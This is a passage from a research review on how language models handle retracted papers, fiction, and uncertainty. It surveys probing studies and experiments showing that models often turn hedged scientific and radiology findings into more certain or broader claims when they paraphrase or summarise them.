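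Web access doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI tools, some of which search the literature, five questions about each of 15 retracted articles. The best, ChatGPT 5, answered all five correctly for eight articles. Three tools made specifically for research didn't do so for any article. The study tested products, so it can't separate what the models had retained from what their searches found.

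### How rare retractions change the figures

A false alarm rate below 0.1% can still matter because journals retract so few papers. The 12,229 retracted papers are about 0.03% of the documents in peS2o. *Visibility of retractions* (Decullier, Huot and colleagues, 2013) gives a similar figure of 0.02% for the medical database Medline. Overall accuracy would therefore be even more misleading here than in the CoNLL task on hedges.

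Let r be the share of papers that are retracted, s the share of retracted papers that a model flags and f the share of sound papers that it flags. The probability that a flagged paper really is retracted is

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

The average s across Thelwall's three models is 15%. The value of f is 0.057%, counting only usable answers to titles and abstracts. The table applies these rates to a million papers with the same share of retractions as peS2o.

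| | Retracted | Not retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 47 | 573 |
| Not flagged | 267 | 999,113 |

Only about one in 13 of the model's retraction flags would be correct. The true share is probably lower, because Thelwall chose famous retractions and a model is less likely to know about obscure ones. At the 4.5% false alarm rate for Boldt's namesakes, fewer than one flag in 280 would be correct, even if the model caught half of all retractions.

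An answer of "not retracted" is almost uninformative because it lowers the probability of a retraction only from 0.031% to 0.027%.

The models still flagged retracted articles about 260 times as often as the MDPI articles, so a flag is strong evidence when there is already reason for suspicion. If half the papers on a list were retracted and the same rates held, nearly every flag would be right. But the Boldt results suggest that the rates would not hold, because the sound papers on a list of suspect papers tend to resemble the retracted ones.

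### Connecting the notice with the claim

Thelwall named the article in the question, which made it easier to answer than the one most users would ask. Someone who asks whether a drug reduces migraines doesn't mention the trial behind the claim. To answer well, a model must connect the drug to the trial and the trial to its retraction.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this kind of two-step recall with invented facts. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models could recall each fact, but when asked directly where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance. The models succeeded when they reasoned in writing first, or when both facts appeared in the same training document.

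Retraction notices may fail to affect answers for the same reason, although the evidence is indirect. Balesni and colleagues also found that models could often combine a new fact with one from pretraining, and a real article and its retraction notice may both come from pretraining. The two-step problem also cannot explain Thelwall's results, because recalling a named article's status takes only one step.

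Models do much better when the input includes the label. Thelwall's comparison group accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and eight of the nine answers based on their full texts were right. Gracia found a similar effect with errors in EU law. Given an original passage and its official correction without labels, five models chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When the prompt gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time.

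Gracia suggests linking each document in a dataset to any correction or retraction notice, so that developers can drop, replace or flag the text. Dropping the text is the safer choice for now, because the experiments with source tags and written warnings gave mixed results and Gracia did not test labels in training data.

### Labels on web pages

Web corpora can lose a label even when it is on the same page as the text it describes. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that the builders of C4, a widely used web corpus, kept only lines that ended in end punctuation. This rule removed headings, which rarely end in a full stop. It would also remove a title beginning with "RETRACTED:", or "Opinion" or "Satire" on a line of its own, while keeping the sentences underneath. It would keep a notice written as a full sentence, such as "This article is satire."

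*AICC* (2025) deletes a page's header and aside elements before extracting the main text, so a label in either place disappears. The software used to build another corpus, DCLM, keeps about 10% more text than a common alternative, including some section titles. Neither Freeburg nor *AICC* counts how many opinion or satire labels survive, so the size of the loss is unknown. But a model may be trained on such pages without the labels that showed human readers the text was not news.

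## How models represent fact, fiction and uncertainty internally

A web page can lose its "satire" or "fiction" label when it is added to a training corpus, but a model may still learn what kind of text it was. Nothing in the Harry Potter novels states that Hogwarts doesn't exist, yet a language model can assign almost no probability to Hogwarts being a real school. Researchers study how models separate fact from fiction by measuring the probabilities a model assigns to words and the activations it computes before it answers.

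These measurements are easy to misinterpret because three properties of a claim often occur together. Most claims in an encyclopedia are true, appear in many other texts and are stated without a hedge, so a probe trained on them could be detecting any of the three. The table separates these properties, and all but its last example are adapted from a dataset that Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) use in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*.

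| Claim | True? | Familiar? | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India. | Yes | Yes | Bare assertion |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic. | No | The names, but not the claim | Bare assertion |
| Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. | Only in a cartoon | Yes | Bare assertion |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates. | No such places exist | No | Bare assertion |
| They say Surat is in India. | Yes | Yes | Rumour |

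### Changing which statements count as true

Dies and colleagues studied 21 open models, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, using statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Some statements are true, some are false, and two other kinds, fictional and synthetic, are neither true nor false of the real world. The fictional statements come from existing stories. One example is "Snozzberry is a type of berry", which uses a word Roald Dahl invented. The synthetic statements use names generated by a program that imitates the letter pairs in real or fictional names. The researchers removed any generated name that turned out to exist.

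A model has probably read about snozzberries but not about Norminsk, so comparing the two kinds gives a rough test of familiarity. To check this, Dies and colleagues calculated the average probability that each model gave to the tokens naming the things in a statement:

Fam(s) = (1/|O|) Σ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Here O is the set of those tokens in statement s. On average, true statements scored highest, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones. The ranking supports the design, but the measure isn't independent of truth. A model that has learned that Surat is in India will give "India" a high probability partly because the statement is true.

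In their main experiment, Dies and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all the others. They then relabeled the fictional or synthetic statements as true and trained a new probe. Finally, they counted how many actually true statements the first probe had recognized but the new one rejected. They call these rejections "retractions".

Another version of the experiment used prompts. Each prompt gave the model 100 fictional or synthetic statements, then asked whether a true statement about the real world was true, false or neither. Any answer other than "true" counted as a retraction if the model had accepted the statement without the added text. The table gives the median retraction rates across the 21 models.

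| Statements in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, imitating real names | 51% | 49% |
| Synthetic, imitating fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

With the probes, the median rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for word meanings. The probe and prompt versions change different things, so comparing their rates can't establish that a model's internal representation of truth is stable and only its answers are fragile. Retraining a probe moves its decision boundary but leaves the model's activations unchanged, whereas putting 100 strange statements in the prompt can change the activations for everything that follows. A fair comparison would apply the original probe to activations recorded after the strange statements.

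The prompted results suggest that familiarity matters, because claims about Norminsk disturbed answers about real cities more than claims about Bikini Bottom did. The pattern was similar when Dies and colleagues used a prompt full of true statements as the baseline, so the extra text alone doesn't explain it. Claims about Bikini Bottom may have had less effect because a model associates the name with a cartoon, which has no bearing on real geography, but has no such association for Norminsk.

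Some retractions may also be reasonable. Models often retracted ambiguous statements, such as the claim that Lima is in the United States. That is true of Lima, Ohio, but most readers would think of Lima, Peru.

### Real or fictional

Sutradhar and Roger used a more direct measure when they checked whether training on false claims had damaged their models' sense of reality. They asked whether a named thing was real or fictional, supplied the opening words "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

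p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

They averaged this over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. One set of 24 pairs matched well-known fictional things with real things of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College and Mordor with Patagonia. Another set of 24 matched newly invented things with real ones, such as the mineral "orrenite" with olivine. The table gives the average p(e) for Qwen3-8B as its developers released it and after two kinds of further training.

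| Things in the question | Original model | Trained on one false claim | Trained to believe claims in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fiction | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Their real matches | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.994 |
| Invented things | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |
| Their real matches | 0.946 | 0.963 | 0.958 |

The original model separated fact from fiction almost perfectly. For Hogwarts, this is good evidence that the model retained epistemic status, because it must have learned from its training text that the school is fictional.

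Orrenite scored nearly as low, but the model can't have learned that orrenite is fictional. It more likely treated an unknown name as a sign of fiction, particularly since the question didn't allow the answer "I've never heard of it". If so, real but obscure things would also get lower scores. That may be why the real matches for the invented things, which include the English village of Ravenglass and a pheasant under its Latin name, averaged only 0.946.

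The effects of further training seem to support this explanation. Training a model on confident documents about a single false claim made it more credulous about both invented things and known fiction, but its average rose further for invented things, to 0.343, compared with 0.063 for known fiction. The contrast is smaller in terms of odds, p/(1 − p), which rose roughly 65-fold for invented things and 34-fold for known fiction.

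### Plausible and implausible events

A model could also recognize some fiction because the events in it couldn't happen. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how models internally represent four kinds of event. Their examples are ways to chill a drink. Using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, using fire is impossible and using "yesterday" is inconceivable.

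For every two kinds of sentence, they paired similar sentences, one of each kind, and subtracted the model's activations for one from those for the other. The average of these differences, v̄ = (1/n) Σ (r₊ − r₋), is a direction in activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along v̄.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or beat sentence probability at classifying events. Sentence probability is a poor guide because it also depends on things like how common the words are. The directions also worked on sentence pairs designed to rule out simple word association, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". During training, the models learned to separate inconceivable events from the rest early, and improbable events from impossible ones last. Young children also have trouble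 telling those last two apart.

However, plausibility depends on the event described, not on whether the text presents it as fact, fiction or uncertain. A realistic novel describes mostly plausible events that never happened. "The drug may reduce migraines" describes the same event as "the drug reduces migraines", so a perfect measure of plausibility would give both sentences the same score.

### Choosing words that fit the evidence

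It helps to know whether a model uses "may" correctly before looking for its internal representation of the word. *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) tested this with short stories. Despite its title, the paper examined the models' word choices, not their activations.

In one story, somebody has hidden a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out the red and green boxes, the toy "has to" be in the blue one, but if it rules out only the red box, the toy "may" be there. Each of the 150 stories had both versions, and the model had to choose the better expression.

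Another experiment used 30 stories in which one character moves an object while another is away. The model had to choose "know", "believe" or "doubt" to complete statements about where the object is and where each character will look for it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The "both right" columns count a pair of contrasting questions only if the model answered both correctly.

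| Model | "May" or "has to" | Both right | "Know", "believe" or "doubt" | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 51.2 | 2.4 | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3 | 45.1 | 41.9 | 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 11.8 | 41.3 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.3 | 64.7 | 62.5 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.3 | 90.7 | 60.8 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.6 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 40.3 |
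| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.1 | 82.2 | 72.8 | 54.2 |

Three of the four small models did little better than chance with "may" and "has to". Qwen2 7B almost never got both versions of a story right, so it mostly gave the same answer regardless of the evidence. The larger models did much better, although adults in an earlier study with similar stories scored 97% to 100%.

Across the models, accuracy was higher when the right answer was "has to" than when it was "may". These were the only two options, so every mistake on a "may" story was a choice of "has to" when the evidence left another box open. The models therefore overstated certainty more often than they understated it.

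The results for "know", "believe" and "doubt" are harder to interpret because the answer key is debatable. Models did much better on statements about the object than on statements about where a character would look. If Ella left before Hunter moved the pear from the bottle, the keyed answer is that the narrator "believes" she will look in the bottle, although many people would say they "know" she will. If the story puts the pear in an envelope, the keyed answer to "the pear is in the box" is "doubt", which understates what the reader knows. Li and colleagues didn't give the task to people, so nobody knows how many would agree with the key.

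### A direction for expressed doubt

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of hedging inside models. They define verbal uncertainty as the doubt an answer would leave in a listener's mind, or 1 − P(claim | answer, question). "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". They measured verbal uncertainty by having another language model score the answers.

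To find the direction, Ji and colleagues collected questions that a model answered with the most doubt and questions it answered with the least. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. They then averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(h | doubtful answer) − mean(h | confident answer)

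They did this separately for each model layer and scaled every r to the same length. The two groups of questions formed distinct clusters from the middle layers on. The directions were also similar across three sets of trivia questions, so they don't depend on one dataset's topics.

Ji and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of the direction to the activations (h + αr). A positive α made answers sound more doubtful, and a negative α made them sound more confident.

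Verbal uncertainty was only loosely related to what Ji and colleagues call semantic uncertainty. They estimated semantic uncertainty by sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups, which is zero if every answer means the same thing. The table gives the correlation between the two.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
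|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

The lowest figures probably exaggerate the mismatch. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its semantic uncertainty is low because the answers all mean the same thing, even though they express great doubt. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer 43% of the questions and had a correlation of 0.05, while the 70-billion-parameter version refused 14% and had a correlation of 0.59.

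The direction is also harder to interpret because it seems to combine hedging an answer with declining to give one. In another experiment, Ji and colleagues steered a model towards doubt only when its semantic uncertainty exceeded its verbal uncertainty. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B's confident wrong answers fell from 40.2% of the total to 26.2%. About half of this drop came from wrong answers that were now hedged, and most of the rest came from wrong answers that became refusals. On PopQA, nearly all of the drop came from a decline in wrong answers as refusals rose.

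Part of the benefit didn't depend on the direction. When Ji and colleagues added random vectors of similar strength, confident wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%. The real direction reduced them to 19.0%, and its advantage was much clearer on the other two datasets.

This work concerns a model's own doubt about a trivia answer. Ji and colleagues did not test whether the same direction responds when a model reads a hedged claim in someone else's text, such as "the drug may reduce migraines."

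### Readable properties and used properties

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein take seriously the idea that models have beliefs, but they require that a model represent which sentences are true and that this representation help guide what the model writes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates whether a linear probe can read a property from whether the model uses it. There is no general answer even to whether a probe can read a property, because the result can change with the model, the layer and the dataset.

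A probe can pick up the format of its examples instead of the property it is meant to detect. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes distinguished three kinds of reasoning task with 100% accuracy, but that differences in the tasks' format fully explained this result. It also reports that the model's reasoning didn't vary with the kind of task, and that interventions showed no link between the probed patterns and its reasoning. A probe for fiction could have the same problem if the true sentences came from encyclopedias and the fictional ones from novels. Dies and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same sentence templates for every kind of statement.

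Probes can also recover a model's judgment rather than the correct answer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 had trouble telling subjective statements from objective ones, but that a linear method could still approximately recover the model's wrong answers from its middle layers. Someone who saw only that the method worked might conclude that the model represents subjectivity well.

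Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, found nearly the reverse in a small study of Gemma 3 4B. The model had to classify 85 statements as coherent or as one of several kinds of incoherent statement, such as a contradiction or paradox. A probe separated coherent from incoherent statements with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, while the model's answers reached only 0.67. The model called 58 of the statements paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Its activations may therefore contain information that its answers don't reflect. But every coherent statement was a specially written control, so the probe could have detected some other feature of the controls.

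An internal signal that tracks behaviour in one model may not track it in another. Sutradhar and Roger decoded signs of falsehood from models' activations and compared them with how often a model kept a false claim after two challenges. A model they had trained with reinforcement learning was less likely to keep claims with stronger signs of falsehood (a rank correlation of −0.37). Before that training, the correlation was 0.03.

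Interventions, such as Ji's steering and Nguyen and Salim's changes to attention, give better evidence that a model uses a representation. Lepori and colleagues also report some preliminary success in using their plausibility directions to steer what models write. But interventions need controls too, since the random vectors had an effect.

### Probing the markers themselves

Nobody seems to have published a probe for hedges, attribution or factive verbs that separates the marker from the truth and familiarity of the claim. The nearest evidence on attribution comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 study of models playing historical characters. The study trained one probe to separate true from false statements and another to separate falsehoods that people of an era believed from falsehoods they did not. The probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, so moving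 activations along one barely changes the reading on the other. A model can therefore contain information about what people believed that is distinct from its information about what is true. However, according to the paper, truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. The second probe could have a similar weakness.

The best evidence on factive verbs comes from the probabilities models assign. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* found that models were more biased towards mistaken beliefs after "thinks" than in passages where a character merely looks for a book, and that this effect was stronger in larger models. The verb clearly affects the prediction, but the result doesn't show how models represent it.

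Work on hearsay has the same gap. Jhang suggests that the phrase "someone said that" may lead a model to reason about the act of speaking instead of the claim, which would explain why hearsay sometimes moved the model's estimates in the wrong direction. Testing this would require looking at the model's activations as well as its answers.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) separates statements that are true in fact from statements that are faithful to a text in the prompt, a distinction that such a test would need. If a leaflet says that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic, "according to the leaflet, Palembang is in the Dominican Republic" is accurate even though the leaflet is wrong.

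A direct test could combine true and false claims, and familiar and unfamiliar ones, with every kind of marker. A probe for hedging should give similar readings for "Surat may be in India" and "Norminsk may be in Jamoates". It should also detect hedges that were not in its training data, such as "remains to be shown", but not respond to the "may" in "patients may take the drug with food", which gives permission. Researchers could also remove the hedging signal while a model reads that a drug may reduce migraines. If the model uses that signal, its answers should express more certainty that the drug works, while its answers about what the drug is and who makes it should stay the same.

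## Changes in certainty when models rewrite text

A model can drop hedges when it rewrites a sentence, even though they are in its input. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that describes extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone and mentions chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, as one of several possible causes. When Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report, it attributed the space to COPD. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating the patient for COPD too soon.

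### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues call such changes certainty distortion. They write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1. If x₀ is the original and x₁ is the model's version, the change in certainty is

δ = c(x₁) − c(x₀)

In the COPD example δ is positive, because the paraphrase sounds more certain. The distortion rate for a set of N rewrites is the share in which δ is not zero:

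CD = (1/N) Σ 1[δᵢ ≠ 0]

The rate counts all changes equally, so a slightly firmer tone counts as much as the loss of "possibly".

Nobody can measure c(x) directly. Earlier researchers trained classifiers to score the certainty of single sentences, but the scores barely change when a sentence that already sounds fairly sure is reworded. One classifier gave 0.997 to a statement that some findings "suggested" the liver's importance in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which the findings "strongly support" it.

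Belem and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly. The judge saw them as "Text A" and "Text B", reasoned about which one stated its main finding more confidently, and chose one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two verdicts favored different texts, the researchers counted the pair as unchanged.

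To check the judge, 129 people each compared 20 of 240 pairs of scientific statements. They agreed only weakly with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, on the same scale as kappa. The judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the group's average, compared with 0.34 between the typical person and the average of the others. The judge therefore predicts the average reader's judgment better than one randomly chosen reader would. But readers often disagree about whether a particular rewrite changed the certainty, and no measure can remove that disagreement. The participants didn't judge any radiology sentences.

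The judge sometimes finds a change where none was intended. In a preliminary test with a simpler prompt, it compared 100 findings with versions that other models had written to sound equally certain. It rated 9 of the versions more certain and 4 less certain. Some of these 13 changes may be real, since people also had trouble agreeing on such pairs. Even so, a distortion rate of 10% or 15% may not be far above the judge's own error rate. The judge detected the change in 99 of 100 deliberately weakened findings and 91 of 100 deliberately strengthened ones.

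### Sentences from science and radiology

Five models rewrote 397 findings from research articles and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the radiology sentences because they expressed uncertainty. The models paraphrased every finding and radiology sentence. They also rewrote each finding as a sentence for the *New York Times* and each radiology sentence in simpler language. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty, followed by the number of increases in certainty for every decrease.

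| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
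| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. For example, one article said that happiness at having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini changed this to "is". Other researchers reported studies that "provide evidence" that growth factors can make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude Haiku's news version began "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence".

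GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were the exceptions on science, lowering certainty about as often as they raised it. Llama also lowered certainty more often than it raised it in radiology, but this result may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues repeated the analysis with one of the older classifiers, Llama raised certainty in 11.8% of radiology paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%.

A tentative sentence can gain more certainty than it can lose, so some increases are expected. To account for this, Belem and colleagues ranked the original sentences by certainty. Among the science sentences, every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50% to 75% of the most tentative quarter more certain, but made only 20% to 50% of the most confident quarter less certain. The sentences' starting certainty therefore doesn't explain the whole imbalance.

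Most of the changes were slight. The rate for news rewriting falls from 44.3–75.3% to 4.3–15.6% when counting only the pairs that the judge called clearly different. Four of the five models still increased certainty more often than they decreased it.

The prompts may also have affected the rates. The prompt for science paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which encourages models to replace even a well-chosen "may". The prompt for radiology paraphrases had no such instruction, and the one for simplification required models to preserve all clinical information. Belem and colleagues explain the lower rates in radiology differently. They suggest that models may have been exposed to similar scientific claims in pretraining and reuse familiar wording, but have no prior information about an individual patient. The study tested neither explanation.

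The judge also compared the scientific findings with news sentences that people had written about them, and found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the pairs, about half the lowest rate for the models' news versions. Belem and colleagues caution that this is not a controlled comparison, because the human writers may have had more context and different editorial goals. The choice of pairs may also have favoured the humans. The study used only findings whose news versions people had rated as a close match in content, which could have excluded some of the worst human distortions.

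### Larger models and whole documents

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from three of the families on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. The table shows the percentage of all rewrites that increased certainty and the percentage that decreased it.

| Model | News, raised | News, lowered | Radiology, raised | Radiology, lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
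| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

Larger Claude models raised certainty in news text less often, though Opus 4.7 still changed it in more than half of its rewrites. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty in news text about twice as often as it raised it. A general tendency of language models to exaggerate can't explain that result, which suggests that the bias depends on the model and the task.

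The imbalance was stronger when the five original models rewrote or summarized 500 whole abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match, with between 3 and 11 increases for every decrease. In whole radiology findings sections, they changed only 2% to 5% of matched claims. These figures are less reliable than those for sentences because the judge first had to find the matching claims, and nobody has checked its work on documents against independent human ratings.

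### Repeated rewriting

Text often goes through several rewrites, such as when one person summarizes a report and another simplifies the summary. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, and compared every version with the original.

In the science text, nearly all the distortion had already appeared after the first paraphrase. In the radiology text, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Decreases hardly grew and stayed below 15% for every model except Llama. In one chain, the wording about fluid around the lungs changed from "could" to "may be present" and then to "are present", which states it as a fact.

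One possible reason is that the radiology sentences contained about three times as many epistemic markers per word, so the models had more of them to weaken. This is partly because so many uncertain sentences were selected for the study. Information is also lost permanently along the chain, because once a paraphrase states flatly that the fluid is present, the next one has no sign that the radiologist was unsure. This fits the study's finding that radiology sentences that became more certain than the original rarely changed back.

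### Telling models to keep the uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to preserve the original's degree of certainty. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the science prompts, one after another, telling the model to preserve the meaning, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. Together, the instructions cut the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

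The first two instructions left the bias towards certainty intact. With the third added, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced out, but about four in ten rewrites still differed from their source. The balance is therefore of limited help to someone who reads a single rewrite.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) found a similar partial benefit with longer clinical texts. They collected 1,200 sections of hospital notes, radiology reports and pathology reports, and used fixed rules to extract 9,184 pairs of a medical finding and a cue, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then summarized each text for another clinician and rewrote it for a patient.

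The table gives the range across the three models. The last two rows cover only findings that the model's version still mentioned.

| | Summary, plain prompt | Summary, told to keep hedges | For patients, plain prompt | For patients, told to keep hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings still mentioned | 50–55% | 59–68% | 33–48% | 37–51% |
| Same level of certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% | 34–39% | 43–48% |
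| Cue removed, now a definite statement | 38–42% | 24–29% | 43–45% | 34–40% |

The models did worst on the versions for patients, who are least able to notice that a doctor was unsure. However, some of the lost cues were firm denials, such as "no pneumonia", rather than hedges. Such denials make up more than a third of the pairs. The automatic matching may also have missed hedges that a model put into everyday words. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the extracted pairs and found that 82% were correct. The exact percentages are therefore less trustworthy than the improvement between prompts, which appeared for every model and both tasks.

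### Overgeneralized summaries of research

A summary can keep a hedge and still overstate a finding by broadening it. If a trial finds that a drug may reduce migraines in women over 60, the summary "the drug may reduce migraines" is just as tentative but covers many more people. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examines this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models.

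They counted a conclusion as generalized if it did at least one of three things:

- made a claim about a whole category without a quantifier ("statins reduce heart attacks"), which linguists call a generic
- described a result in the present tense instead of the past
- recommended an action

One original abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, and left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period.

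The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles. The coders agreed well (kappa of at least 0.79) with an independent colleague who didn't know where each text came from. People evidently agree much more easily on tense and quantifiers than on how certain a sentence sounds.

The table shows how many of the summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the original abstracts did. A dash means that Peters and Chin-Yee did not test that combination.

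| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Newer models tended to generalize more. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals, but the count of generalizations still rose from 19 for Claude 2 to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

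Telling models to avoid inaccuracies made generalized conclusions more likely for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds of one overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to. A simpler explanation may be that the prompt produced longer summaries. A summary counted as generalized if it contained one broad claim, so a longer summary gave the model more chances to make one. In the studies by Belem and by Du, Lu and Qu, the more useful instructions named the uncertainty that the model had to keep.

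Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full articles with summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", which overstates the difference. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, odds 4.85 times as high would mean 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice as many. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press office might have generalized more often than they did.

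No direct replication seems to have appeared, but Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, looked for a possible cause. They showed generic, past-tense and hedged versions of 18 research conclusions to 432 people and to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated the generic versions about one point more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.7 points higher than laypeople did. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them slightly less credible than laypeople did.

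When asked how best to report a significant result of medium size, 64% of people chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time. The published version of *Generics in science communication* raises the possibility that models overuse generics in summaries because they overestimate how credible generics are. DeepSeek's answers fit this explanation less well, because it also rated generics highly but preferred "this study suggests" 56% of the time, much as people did. Neither model wrote summaries in this study, so the link between credibility ratings and overuse is speculative.

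### Why rewrites become more certain

Random sampling can't be the cause of the distortion. Models normally pick each token partly at random, so an unlucky pick could lose a hedge. But when Belem and colleagues repeated the science tasks with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly through more increases in certainty. If anything, random sampling makes the bias look smaller.

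Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for overgeneralization. Removing the randomness lowered the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different models and tasks, and a claim's scope is different from its certainty. Together, though, they don't support a low-randomness setting as a general fix.

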